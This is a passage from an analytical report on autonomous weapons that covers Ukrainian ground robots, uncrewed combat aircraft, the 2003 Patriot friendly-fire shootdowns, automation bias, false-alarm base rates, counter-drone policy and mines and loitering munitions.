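The rule for when to check first gives the same answer. *H*, the harm from a mistake, is now the price of the robot and its load. *L*, the loss from waiting, may include the danger to whoever checks the road or to troops who run short of ammunition. When *L* is larger than *H*, sending the robot at once is better than checking, however doubtful the route. The delivery must still be worth attempting, which at *q* = 0.2 means its value must be more than four times *H*.

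RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise treats vulnerable radio links as a serious problem for robots that fight as infantry but less of one for supply, evacuation and mine work. A supply robot that loses contact can stop. Russian drones may then destroy it, but nobody is hurt, and sometimes the crew gets it back. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a team whose robot broke down on a road. They sent out another robot with a hook welded to it, and after several attempts the driver caught the first one and towed it home.

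This works only while robots are cheap and plentiful. *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) reports that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. Soldiers using the Lancer have lost a few, some in deep mud, and one soldier said the losses hurt and asked for a cheaper model. A commander with an expensive robot has reason to check the road before sending it, or even to risk people to recover it.

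Russia may already be running short of replacement ground robots. Ukraine claims that heavy losses of these robots have forced Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back into supply runs, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The number in that title is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November.

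### When stopping is not safe

**A wounded passenger** makes failure more serious on the return trip. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Losing the first six cost only money, but if the seventh had failed with him on board, he would probably have died.

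Sending more robots makes it more likely that one reaches the casualty, but it doesn't make the trip back any safer. If each leg succeeds half the time, a unit can keep trying until a robot arrives, but the casualty still has only an even chance of getting home. Stopping when the link is lost is also a poor response on the return journey, because it leaves an injured person in the open. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, a drone hit a robot during a 12-hour evacuation and the robot briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Software that can drive the robot home without a link matters much more in an evacuation than on a supply run, and so does armour. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes an evacuation robot with an armoured capsule that protects the passenger from fragments and small bombs.

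A risky return may still be the best choice, because the soldier could die if left behind and a stretcher party would put several more people in danger. Someone who knows how badly the soldier is hurt and what has happened on that road today should weigh those risks, since the robot's software doesn't have that information.

The Zmiy, a Ukrainian **mine-clearing** robot that costs roughly $20,000, can clear 7,000 square metres a day, about the area of a football pitch. If a mine destroys it, the unit loses a machine but learns where the mine was. A missed mine is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed, and the next people to cross may trust an unsafe path. A force can therefore accept a high rate of lost robots but only a very low rate of missed mines.

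Some units can't abandon the job when their robot fails. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because it lost contact with the robot, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

**Civilians on the road** are in danger even from a vehicle that carries only water. Ukraine's robots mostly work where drones have made ordinary traffic nearly impossible, so their record is a poor guide to how they would perform on a village street or a road full of refugees. The closest evidence is that the Lancer had trouble when soldiers appeared unexpectedly, and there is little reason to think its software would cope better with a child.

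Remote control alone does not solve this. A robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about four metres a second. Lanka's developer mentions link delays of one to two seconds, so the robot would travel four to eight metres before the operator saw anyone step out. The robot therefore has to be able to brake without waiting for the operator. This is far easier to build than target recognition, because the robot can stop for anything in its way without identifying it. Enemy soldiers can halt the robot by standing in front of it, but an army can reasonably accept that risk when the robot is carrying water and civilians may be nearby.

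An error in **a scouting report** can lead to a mistaken attack, even though the scout itself is unarmed. If the scout's software labels a tractor as a rocket launcher, the commander may order a strike on the tractor, which can do much more harm than the loss of the scout would. When a scout breaks down, the commander at least knows that information is missing.

Ukrainian units already closely coordinate scouting and shooting. In the summer of 2025, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun held a road junction for 45 days while drones overhead detected Russian movement and sent targeting data to its remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal. Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which drone pilots reported enemy movements and the robot's operator directed the fire. In both cases, people looked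 at the images. If software had written the reports and the operator had seen nothing else, the operator's approval would have added as little as the reviews of the Minab school did. An operator who also receives the image, with its time and place, can at least disagree with the software's label.

### Uncrewed fighters

An aircraft cannot stop and wait as a ground robot can. Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the US Air Force is nevertheless buying two types of uncrewed jet, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 of them by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

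Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes flight software that takes off and lands the aircraft at the push of a button, and separate mission software that turns a person's commands into manoeuvres. In one test, the mission software controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands. Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot has also directed one of Anduril's aircraft in flight by giving it high-level instructions. Stassis's later article, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026), describes software flying several of the jets together and carrying out tactics against aircraft too far away to see.

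The Air Force stresses that people keep control of the weapons, according to UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test*. Its engineers first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles to learn how it handled, then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The YFQ-44A fired a real air-to-air missile in July 2026, and the YFQ-42A did so in November. Both fired at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, so the tests are evidence that the missiles launch properly, but not that anyone would identify a real aircraft correctly.

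On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports a total loss and no injuries. The company changed the software, and the type was flying again by 21 May. With no one in the cockpit, no pilot was at risk, but a crash in a town could still have killed people. The fault could not have caused an attack, because the autopilot did not decide when to fire.

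Letting software fly the aircraft while a human operator decides whether to fire limits the danger, because both must make a mistake before the aircraft fires at the wrong target. Suppose the software leads the aircraft to a wrong target on one flight in 100, and the operator mistakenly approves one in 100 of those shots. The aircraft then fires at a wrong target on one flight in 10,000. This rate holds only if the software's error does not also mislead the operator. If the operator sees the target only through the same sensors and software, they may approve nearly every wrong shot, and the rate could be close to one flight in 100.

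Movement also affects the decision to fire, because the aircraft's course determines what its sensors can detect and how long the operator has to think. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 misidentified helicopters they could see, and a person approving a shot at long range may have only a symbol on a screen.

The separation between flying and firing also has to hold when the aircraft loses its communications link. The aircraft can then fly home by itself, but it should be unable to fire without a command. This is stricter than supervised autonomy, where the machine attacks unless somebody stops it. However, an enemy with a good jammer could then prevent the aircraft from firing, which gives air forces a strong reason to let the software fire by itself.

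Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people should increasingly command robots instead of controlling them, the way an officer sets a purpose and limits and leaves the details to subordinates. The idea is attractive for movement, because a poor route usually wastes time or loses a machine, but applying it to weapon release would remove the person's last look at the particular target.

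### Arming a supply robot

A supply robot cannot shoot anybody by mistake unless somebody mounts a gun on it. In June 2026 Tencore's TerMIT, a robot that Ukrainian units use for supply, appeared at a Paris arms fair with a remote-controlled weapon station. Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces and says only "a very small number" have combat roles, though armed missions are increasing every month, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*.

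When an operator picks the target and fires, a person still decides to attack, but software can gradually reduce that person's role. The Lowy Institute describes a Ukrainian system for armed robots that uses several cameras and AI to help operators detect people at longer range. Letting a detection trigger the gun would turn the same vehicle, cameras and turret into an autonomous weapon. The vehicle's thousands of supply runs would not show that this was safe, because carrying water doesn't require distinguishing a soldier who is surrendering from one who is fighting. In January 2026, near Lyman, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot whose remote operator could hold fire.

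Loading a robot with explosives removes the separation between driving and attacking more abruptly, because the robot attacks by driving to its target. In the same month, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying twelve anti-tank mines into an attack on a building where Russian troops were sheltering. If software does the driving, a 50-metre error during a water delivery would only inconvenience the waiting soldiers, but the same error with mines aboard could destroy the house next door.

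Stopping is also no longer harmless when a robot is armed. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones stopped the attack. The side that sends the robots still loses fairly little when an attack fails this way, but an armed robot that breaks down leaves a loaded weapon or live explosives for whoever finds it.

Arming a robot also changes who bears the harm. An army that loses its own supply robots has every reason to count the losses carefully, but a mistaken shot harms civilians or surrendering soldiers, who have no part in deciding what error rate is tolerable. A robot that gains a weapon therefore needs a new safety case for the weapon, the software and the new fallback, however well it drives. That may be hard to enforce in Ukraine, where brigades have their own workshops of ten to twelve people who modify robots near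 the front.

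## Missile defence: Phalanx, Iron Dome and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Defence against missiles, rockets and drones is the most widely accepted use of autonomous weapons. Defenders may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, few other things in the sky share its speed and path, and nobody is aboard it. The weapon usually guards a small area, such as one ship or one base, and a person can switch it off. Many people may die if the weapon waits, while a mistaken shot often wastes only ammunition, so the rule for when to check first tends to favour firing. The American directive exempts such supervised defensive weapons from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

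These advantages depend on what else is flying nearby. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have stopped every ballistic missile they fired at, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

### How the defences work

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The three systems cover very different amounts of airspace.

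Phalanx is the US Navy's shipboard gun for close defence. In automatic mode, it uses its own radar to measure the speed and course of approaching objects and fires at any that seem to be attacking the ship. Its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, so it cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, and almost nothing harmless flies low and fast straight at a warship. Even so, in February 1991 the Phalanx on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile's radar, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

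Iron Dome has protected Israeli towns against rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks each rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and the battery launches an interceptor only if that point is in a protected area. A soldier normally approves the launch, and in that mode Iron Dome is semi-autonomous under the American definition. The system doesn't need to identify every object, because it can ignore any rocket that will land in an empty field, whatever its type. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, published in Arms Control Today, reports that American forces used the same approach in 2003, when they left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they would land.

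Patriot guards a much larger area, so far more aircraft that pose no threat come within its range. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

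Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft. The Army first fielded it with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came to trust it.

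### Seconds to impact

Because of the earth's curvature, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves only from about 28 kilometres. That gives the ship about 95 seconds of warning if the missile is flying just below the speed of sound (290 metres a second), and 28 seconds if it is flying at three times the speed of sound (roughly 1,000 metres a second). Once the missile is within Phalanx's range, the ship has about five seconds left at the slower speed and one and a half at the faster.

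Cummings's half-second figure for human reaction time covers only noticing a problem and responding to it. Deciding whether a symbol on a screen is a missile takes longer, because the operator has to read the track, check its identity and perhaps call headquarters. If this takes 20 seconds, the crew has 75 seconds left to stop the slower missile but only 8 to stop the faster one. The crew has no time for such a decision if the missile is already within Phalanx's range.

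*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), written by a US Navy commander, describes a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis defences are set to require human permission, and the crew gets the alarm less than five seconds before missiles hit at three times the speed of sound. Montgomery wrote the story to argue for more autonomy, but its arithmetic is sound. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal to hand the decision to machines and stop most missiles between 10 and 40 nautical miles from the ship, a band that a supersonic missile can cross in under a minute.

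The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about as long.

### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On their screen, the battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded request for an aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

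The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the accident to several failures that coincided. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and its crew didn't know. The aircraft could also have answered in a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

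The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, including the interceptor's flight. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

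The next incident came on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot took the battery for an enemy one. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which reported no American casualties. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, which would mean that nobody was at the controls of a weapon that was supposed to be supervised.

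On 2 April, a Patriot shot down one of two US Navy F/A-18s flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's explanation. A battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported it as a missile. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

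Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When a missile seemed to appear, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. There was no Iraqi missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

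The two accounts contradict each other on whether anyone intended to fire. If Central Command's account is correct, the crews treated one another's reports as confirmation, even though similar radars may make the same error.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile missiles. The software recognises 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It therefore raises about 5 correct alarms (0.99 × 5 = 4.95) and about 10 false ones (0.01 × 995 = 9.95). About two in three alarms are false, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of tracks correctly.

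Let *h* be the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile tracks that the software detects, and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. The probability that a given alarm is correct is then

*p* = *sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

In the example, *p* is about one third. The same software gives very different results when the mix of traffic changes:

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
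|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |

Peacetime is close to the top of the table, where nearly every alarm is false. A heavy missile attack through closed airspace is near the bottom, where an operator who doubted every alarm would mostly be letting missiles through. So a crew can be right to trust the machine during a barrage but not the next morning, when the same software is tracking ordinary flights.

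The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days over Iraq in 2003. If Patriot's software had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those sorties, it would have raised 410 false alarms and 9 correct ones. The actual error rate was far lower, with two mistaken shootdowns, or about one in 20,000 sorties. But the American batteries made only 11 engagements in all, and Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that 18 per cent of these hit friendly aircraft.

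The figure of one in 20,000 is rough, because many flights never came near a battery while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. But a very low error rate per flight can go with a high error rate per shot. In the example with 5 missiles among 1,000 tracks, the software could flag only about one innocent track in 20,000 if 99 alarms in 100 were to be correct. That is 200 times lower than a 1 per cent false-match rate.

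An independent check helps much more than a slightly better classifier. If IFF cleared 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft that the software had wrongly flagged, the ten false alarms would fall to an average of about 0.5, and nine alarms in ten would be correct. But Patriot's computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. When the crew saw no reply from the Tornado, they were rechecking evidence that had helped produce the alarm. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many earlier exercises.

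The decision to fire can also depend on what is known about the enemy. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of Patriot, said there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane while the Iraqi air force was grounded. This is a strong argument against shooting at anything labelled as an aircraft. But holding fire on aircraft would not by itself have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the screens showed them as missiles. The British inquiry's remedy, narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, addresses that error more directly.

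If only one alarm in three is a real missile, whether a ship should fire depends on what the false alarms are likely to be. Suppose a real missile would kill 30 sailors and the ship has no time to check. The expected loss from holding fire is then 10 lives. If the false alarms are two-seat fighters, the expected loss from firing is about 1.3 lives, so the ship should fire. If they are airliners with 150 people aboard, it is 100 lives, and the ship should hold fire. A navy can greatly reduce the chance that a false alarm is an airliner by warning civil aircraft away before it switches the weapon to automatic.

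### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting eight certain interceptions and one probable one. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) counts all nine and adds that the system undoubtedly saved many lives. No Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged caused any damage or deaths. The Army could have prevented several causes of the mistaken shots without giving up any of these interceptions.

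The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. IFF was unreliable. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews had also learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks, but they faced only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

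The Army's own board of inquiry was harsher about training, according to Hawley's 2007 report. It criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement and found the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Patriot units had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but engineers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it.

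Hawley calls what followed automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. He doesn't put most of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He writes that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and shortened their training, apparently assuming that a more automated weapon needs less skill. He argues that it needs more. An operator who steps in only when the machine is wrong has to understand how it works and recognise situations it handles badly, but gets little practice at either.

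Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, and the Defense Science Board took a similar view of the training. Hawley admits that his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make with an automated weapon, but not when or how many. Its findings can therefore show that a crew is badly prepared, but a commander can't use them to work out whether the error rate would be tolerable.

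After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, training was not much longer, soldiers left the job before they became really good at it, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Whether a supervisor can step in

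In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures a weapon's danger by the damage it can do between when it begins to fail and when a person corrects it. Phalanx can fire about 75 rounds a second. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice that it is shooting at the wrong target and switch it off, it will already have fired about 150 rounds.

For a weapon that fast, the useful human decision is whether to switch it to automatic. Before switching, the operator can check that no friendly helicopter is due and that no other ship lies behind the likely line of fire. Once the weapon is on automatic, turning it off can shorten a failure but will probably not prevent the first burst.

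The Patriot operators had a minute in which they might have saved the Tornado's crew, but the information they had was mainly the symbol on the screen. Other information was in codes that the battery had not loaded and an air picture that it couldn't receive. MIT Technology Review describes the Patriot display as a set of icons that present the computers' conclusions. Operators who have only those icons to check will almost always agree with the computers, however much time they have.

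In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says the Army had added a pause for a human decision, but a misunderstood order removed it. A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. The Army's board thought there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. An abort command is worth having, but the operator has only seconds to realise that the decision to fire was wrong.

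Long quiet periods make supervision harder. The general who asked Hawley to study the accidents described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens, and a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to try. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points to similar findings in aerospace, where more automation can increase operators' workload and make it hard for them to understand what the machine is doing. The report concludes that pairing people with machines is not enough to prevent accidents.

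One alternative is to require a person's permission for every shot, as the US Navy usually does with Aegis, the radar and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. Montgomery explains that before a deployment the crew writes if-then rules that sort radar tracks by features such as speed, height, course and IFF reply, based on the threats expected in that region. This is close to the tailoring that the British inquiry found missing in Patriot. The system could then fire by itself, but a keyed switch blocks the launchers until a person turns it. The naval officers Montgomery interviewed didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself, partly because radars can show contacts that don't exist, especially near coasts. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also compares Patriot with Aegis, to show how an organisation's policies influence reliance on a machine.

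The Navy's caution has not prevented mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They believed it was a diving fighter, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both of the jet's crew ejected safely.

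People also shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents in 2026 in which, as far as the reports show, no automatic missile battery was to blame. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter probably fired all three missiles. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American F-16 was lost there on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A ban on automatic fire would probably not have prevented either incident, but better identification might have.

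Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that many ballistic missiles arriving at once would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and that a defence can also fail because operators distrust the machine too much. He advises matching the mode to the situation. That requires a system with more than two settings, but Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing.

### Drones and the air over cities

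Small drones share some of the features that make missile defence suitable for autonomy, since nobody is aboard and they may arrive in large numbers. But their speed and path are less distinctive than a missile's, because they fly slowly and can resemble birds, hobby drones or the defender's own aircraft.

Attack drones also give more warning. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second, so a radar that detects it 5 kilometres away gives the defender 100 seconds, enough for a person to look at a camera image of it. If 30 drones arrive together and each decision takes 10 seconds, one operator can deal with only 10 of them before the rest arrive. The main reason for automatic fire against drones is therefore their number. A defence system could reasonably require a person's approval to fire when it detects one drone, and fire automatically when it detects 30 in closed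 airspace.

The Pentagon is trying to get such defences into use faster. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States and aims to speed up radio-frequency approvals, software approvals and weapon safety reviews. In a corrected version dated 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

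Delay is a risk, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. The memoranda are about buying and approving equipment and, as reported, do not order automatic fire. The task force is to collect hazard assessments and safety measures for use in every review, which could save time without weakening the reviews. Still, officials must report every refusal as a risk but need not report a hasty approval as one, which gives them an incentive to approve. In terms of the rule for when to check first, the Pentagon is asking officials to count *L*, the loss from waiting, more carefully than *H*, the harm from a mistake.

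*H* can be large at home. Over an American base in peacetime, harmless aircraft and drones far outnumber attackers, a mix near the top row of the table. Shooting a drone down over a runway may hurt nobody, but over a housing estate the wreckage, the interceptor or an unexploded warhead can kill people who were in no danger from the drone. Interceptors that miss also fall to the ground. If the drone carries only a camera, letting it go may be the better choice even when the identification is certain. Federal agencies at least recognised this problem in November, when they agreed to counter drones without compromising civilian safety.

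Designers can build in some safeguards that work even when the operator is too slow to step in. They can block the weapon from firing towards a town or an airport approach, use ammunition that destroys itself before it lands, and predict where wreckage will fall, as Iron Dome predicts where rockets will land. They can also use a net or a jammer, which drops less metal, though a jammed drone can still crash and jamming may disturb other aircraft.

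Airliners need a stronger safeguard, because a single false match could kill hundreds of people. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach headquarters and had ten seconds to decide. Iran had not closed its airspace. Grounding civil flights for the night would have left air-defence crews with almost no civilian aircraft to misidentify.

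## Weapons that wait for a target: mines and radar-hunting munitions

A mine may lie armed for years before anything sets it off, and some loitering munitions circle for hours, whereas a defensive gun such as Phalanx fires within seconds of detecting a target. People and vehicles move during that time, so what the commander knew about the area when activating the weapon becomes less reliable. The problem is greater when the weapon stays armed longer, covers a larger area, or operates where more harmless things resemble its target.

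### After the last human look

People walk at about 5 kilometres an hour. Ten seconds after someone last looked at a target, only people who were within about 14 metres could have reached it on foot. That distance grows to 5 kilometres after an hour and 30 after six. The area from which people could have come grows with the square of the time, from about 600 square metres after ten seconds to 79 square kilometres after an hour and more than 2,800 after six. Few people in that area will have walked towards the target, but the commander can no longer rule out that someone has reached it.

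A target's status can also change. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that an attack, for example on a house that enemy soldiers are using, is lawful only if the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings still hold when the weapon strikes. Because the surroundings trigger the weapon, the user has to judge in advance how long those assumptions will hold.

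Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects something. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. They cite a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally felt that laying a mine is already an attack if it directly endangers a person. The ICRC also dates the attack from activation, because people have to make the legal judgements and no person is involved after activation. If the attack began only at detection, the duty to check the target would arise when nobody was involved who could carry it out.

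### Three ways to search

A mine stays in one place and its targets come to it. A simple land mine reacts to weight, while a more elaborate one may react to the magnetic disturbance that a large vehicle causes. A mine covers a tiny area, but while armed it tests everything that crosses that spot against its target profile. The person who laid it may have been certain that only tanks used the road that week, but a month later the front may have moved and farmers may be using the road again.

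**A sensor-fuzed munition** searches a small area for a few seconds. An artillery shell or bomb releases several small warheads over a place where somebody has reported armoured vehicles. In a typical design, each warhead spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. If the readings match a vehicle, the warhead fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof. If nothing matches, the warhead is supposed to destroy itself.

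The last human observation of the target is older than those few seconds, because the shell also takes time to fly. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, which would take it well outside a search circle 200 metres across. If the observation is old, the warhead therefore usually finds nothing. The danger is that another vehicle has since arrived in the same spot, such as an ambulance that has come for the crew of a damaged tank.

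**Harpy**, an Israeli loitering munition, spends hours searching a large area for radar signals, which few objects emit. The user launches it towards an area where enemy air-defence radars may be operating, without needing to know their locations. When its receiver picks up a signal that matches its target profile, it dives at the source and explodes. An air-defence crew can protect itself by keeping its radar off, but then cannot use it to track attacking aircraft, so the weapon may be useful even if it never strikes.

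### How a search area turns into a risk

Suppose a weapon searches for military trucks in an area that also contains civilian ones. Let *n* be the number of look-alike objects per square kilometre, *A* the area searched in square kilometres, and *f* the share of look-alikes that the weapon wrongly accepts as targets. The expected number of false matches is

*m* = *n* × *A* × *f*.

A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres with 0.5 look-alikes per square kilometre examines 50 look-alikes. If it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of them, it makes an average of *m* = 0.5 false matches, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), or 39 per cent. If the same weapon searches only 4 square kilometres, the chance is about 2 per cent.

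| Area searched (km²) | Look-alikes in it | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 400 | 200 | 2 | 86% |

The smallest area in the table is roughly a circle 200 metres across, about what one sensor-fuzed warhead might search. Trumbull's example for the Lieber Institute uses a hundred square miles (about 259 square kilometres), which would give a 73 per cent chance with these numbers.

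The calculation assumes that the look-alikes are scattered at random, that the weapon examines each one once, and that its mistakes are independent. It also assumes that nothing enters or leaves the search area during the search and that no real target sets the weapon off first. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some failures change the results more than others.

The 39 per cent figure depends on the assumption of independence, but the average of 0.5 does not. A weapon might recognise nearly everything correctly but always mistake one model of fuel tanker for a missile launcher. If that model makes up 1 per cent of all look-alikes, the average is unchanged, but most areas would contain no tankers of that model, while a depot might contain ten. A commander who launches ten weapons at the area with the depot could lose all ten to the same mistake.

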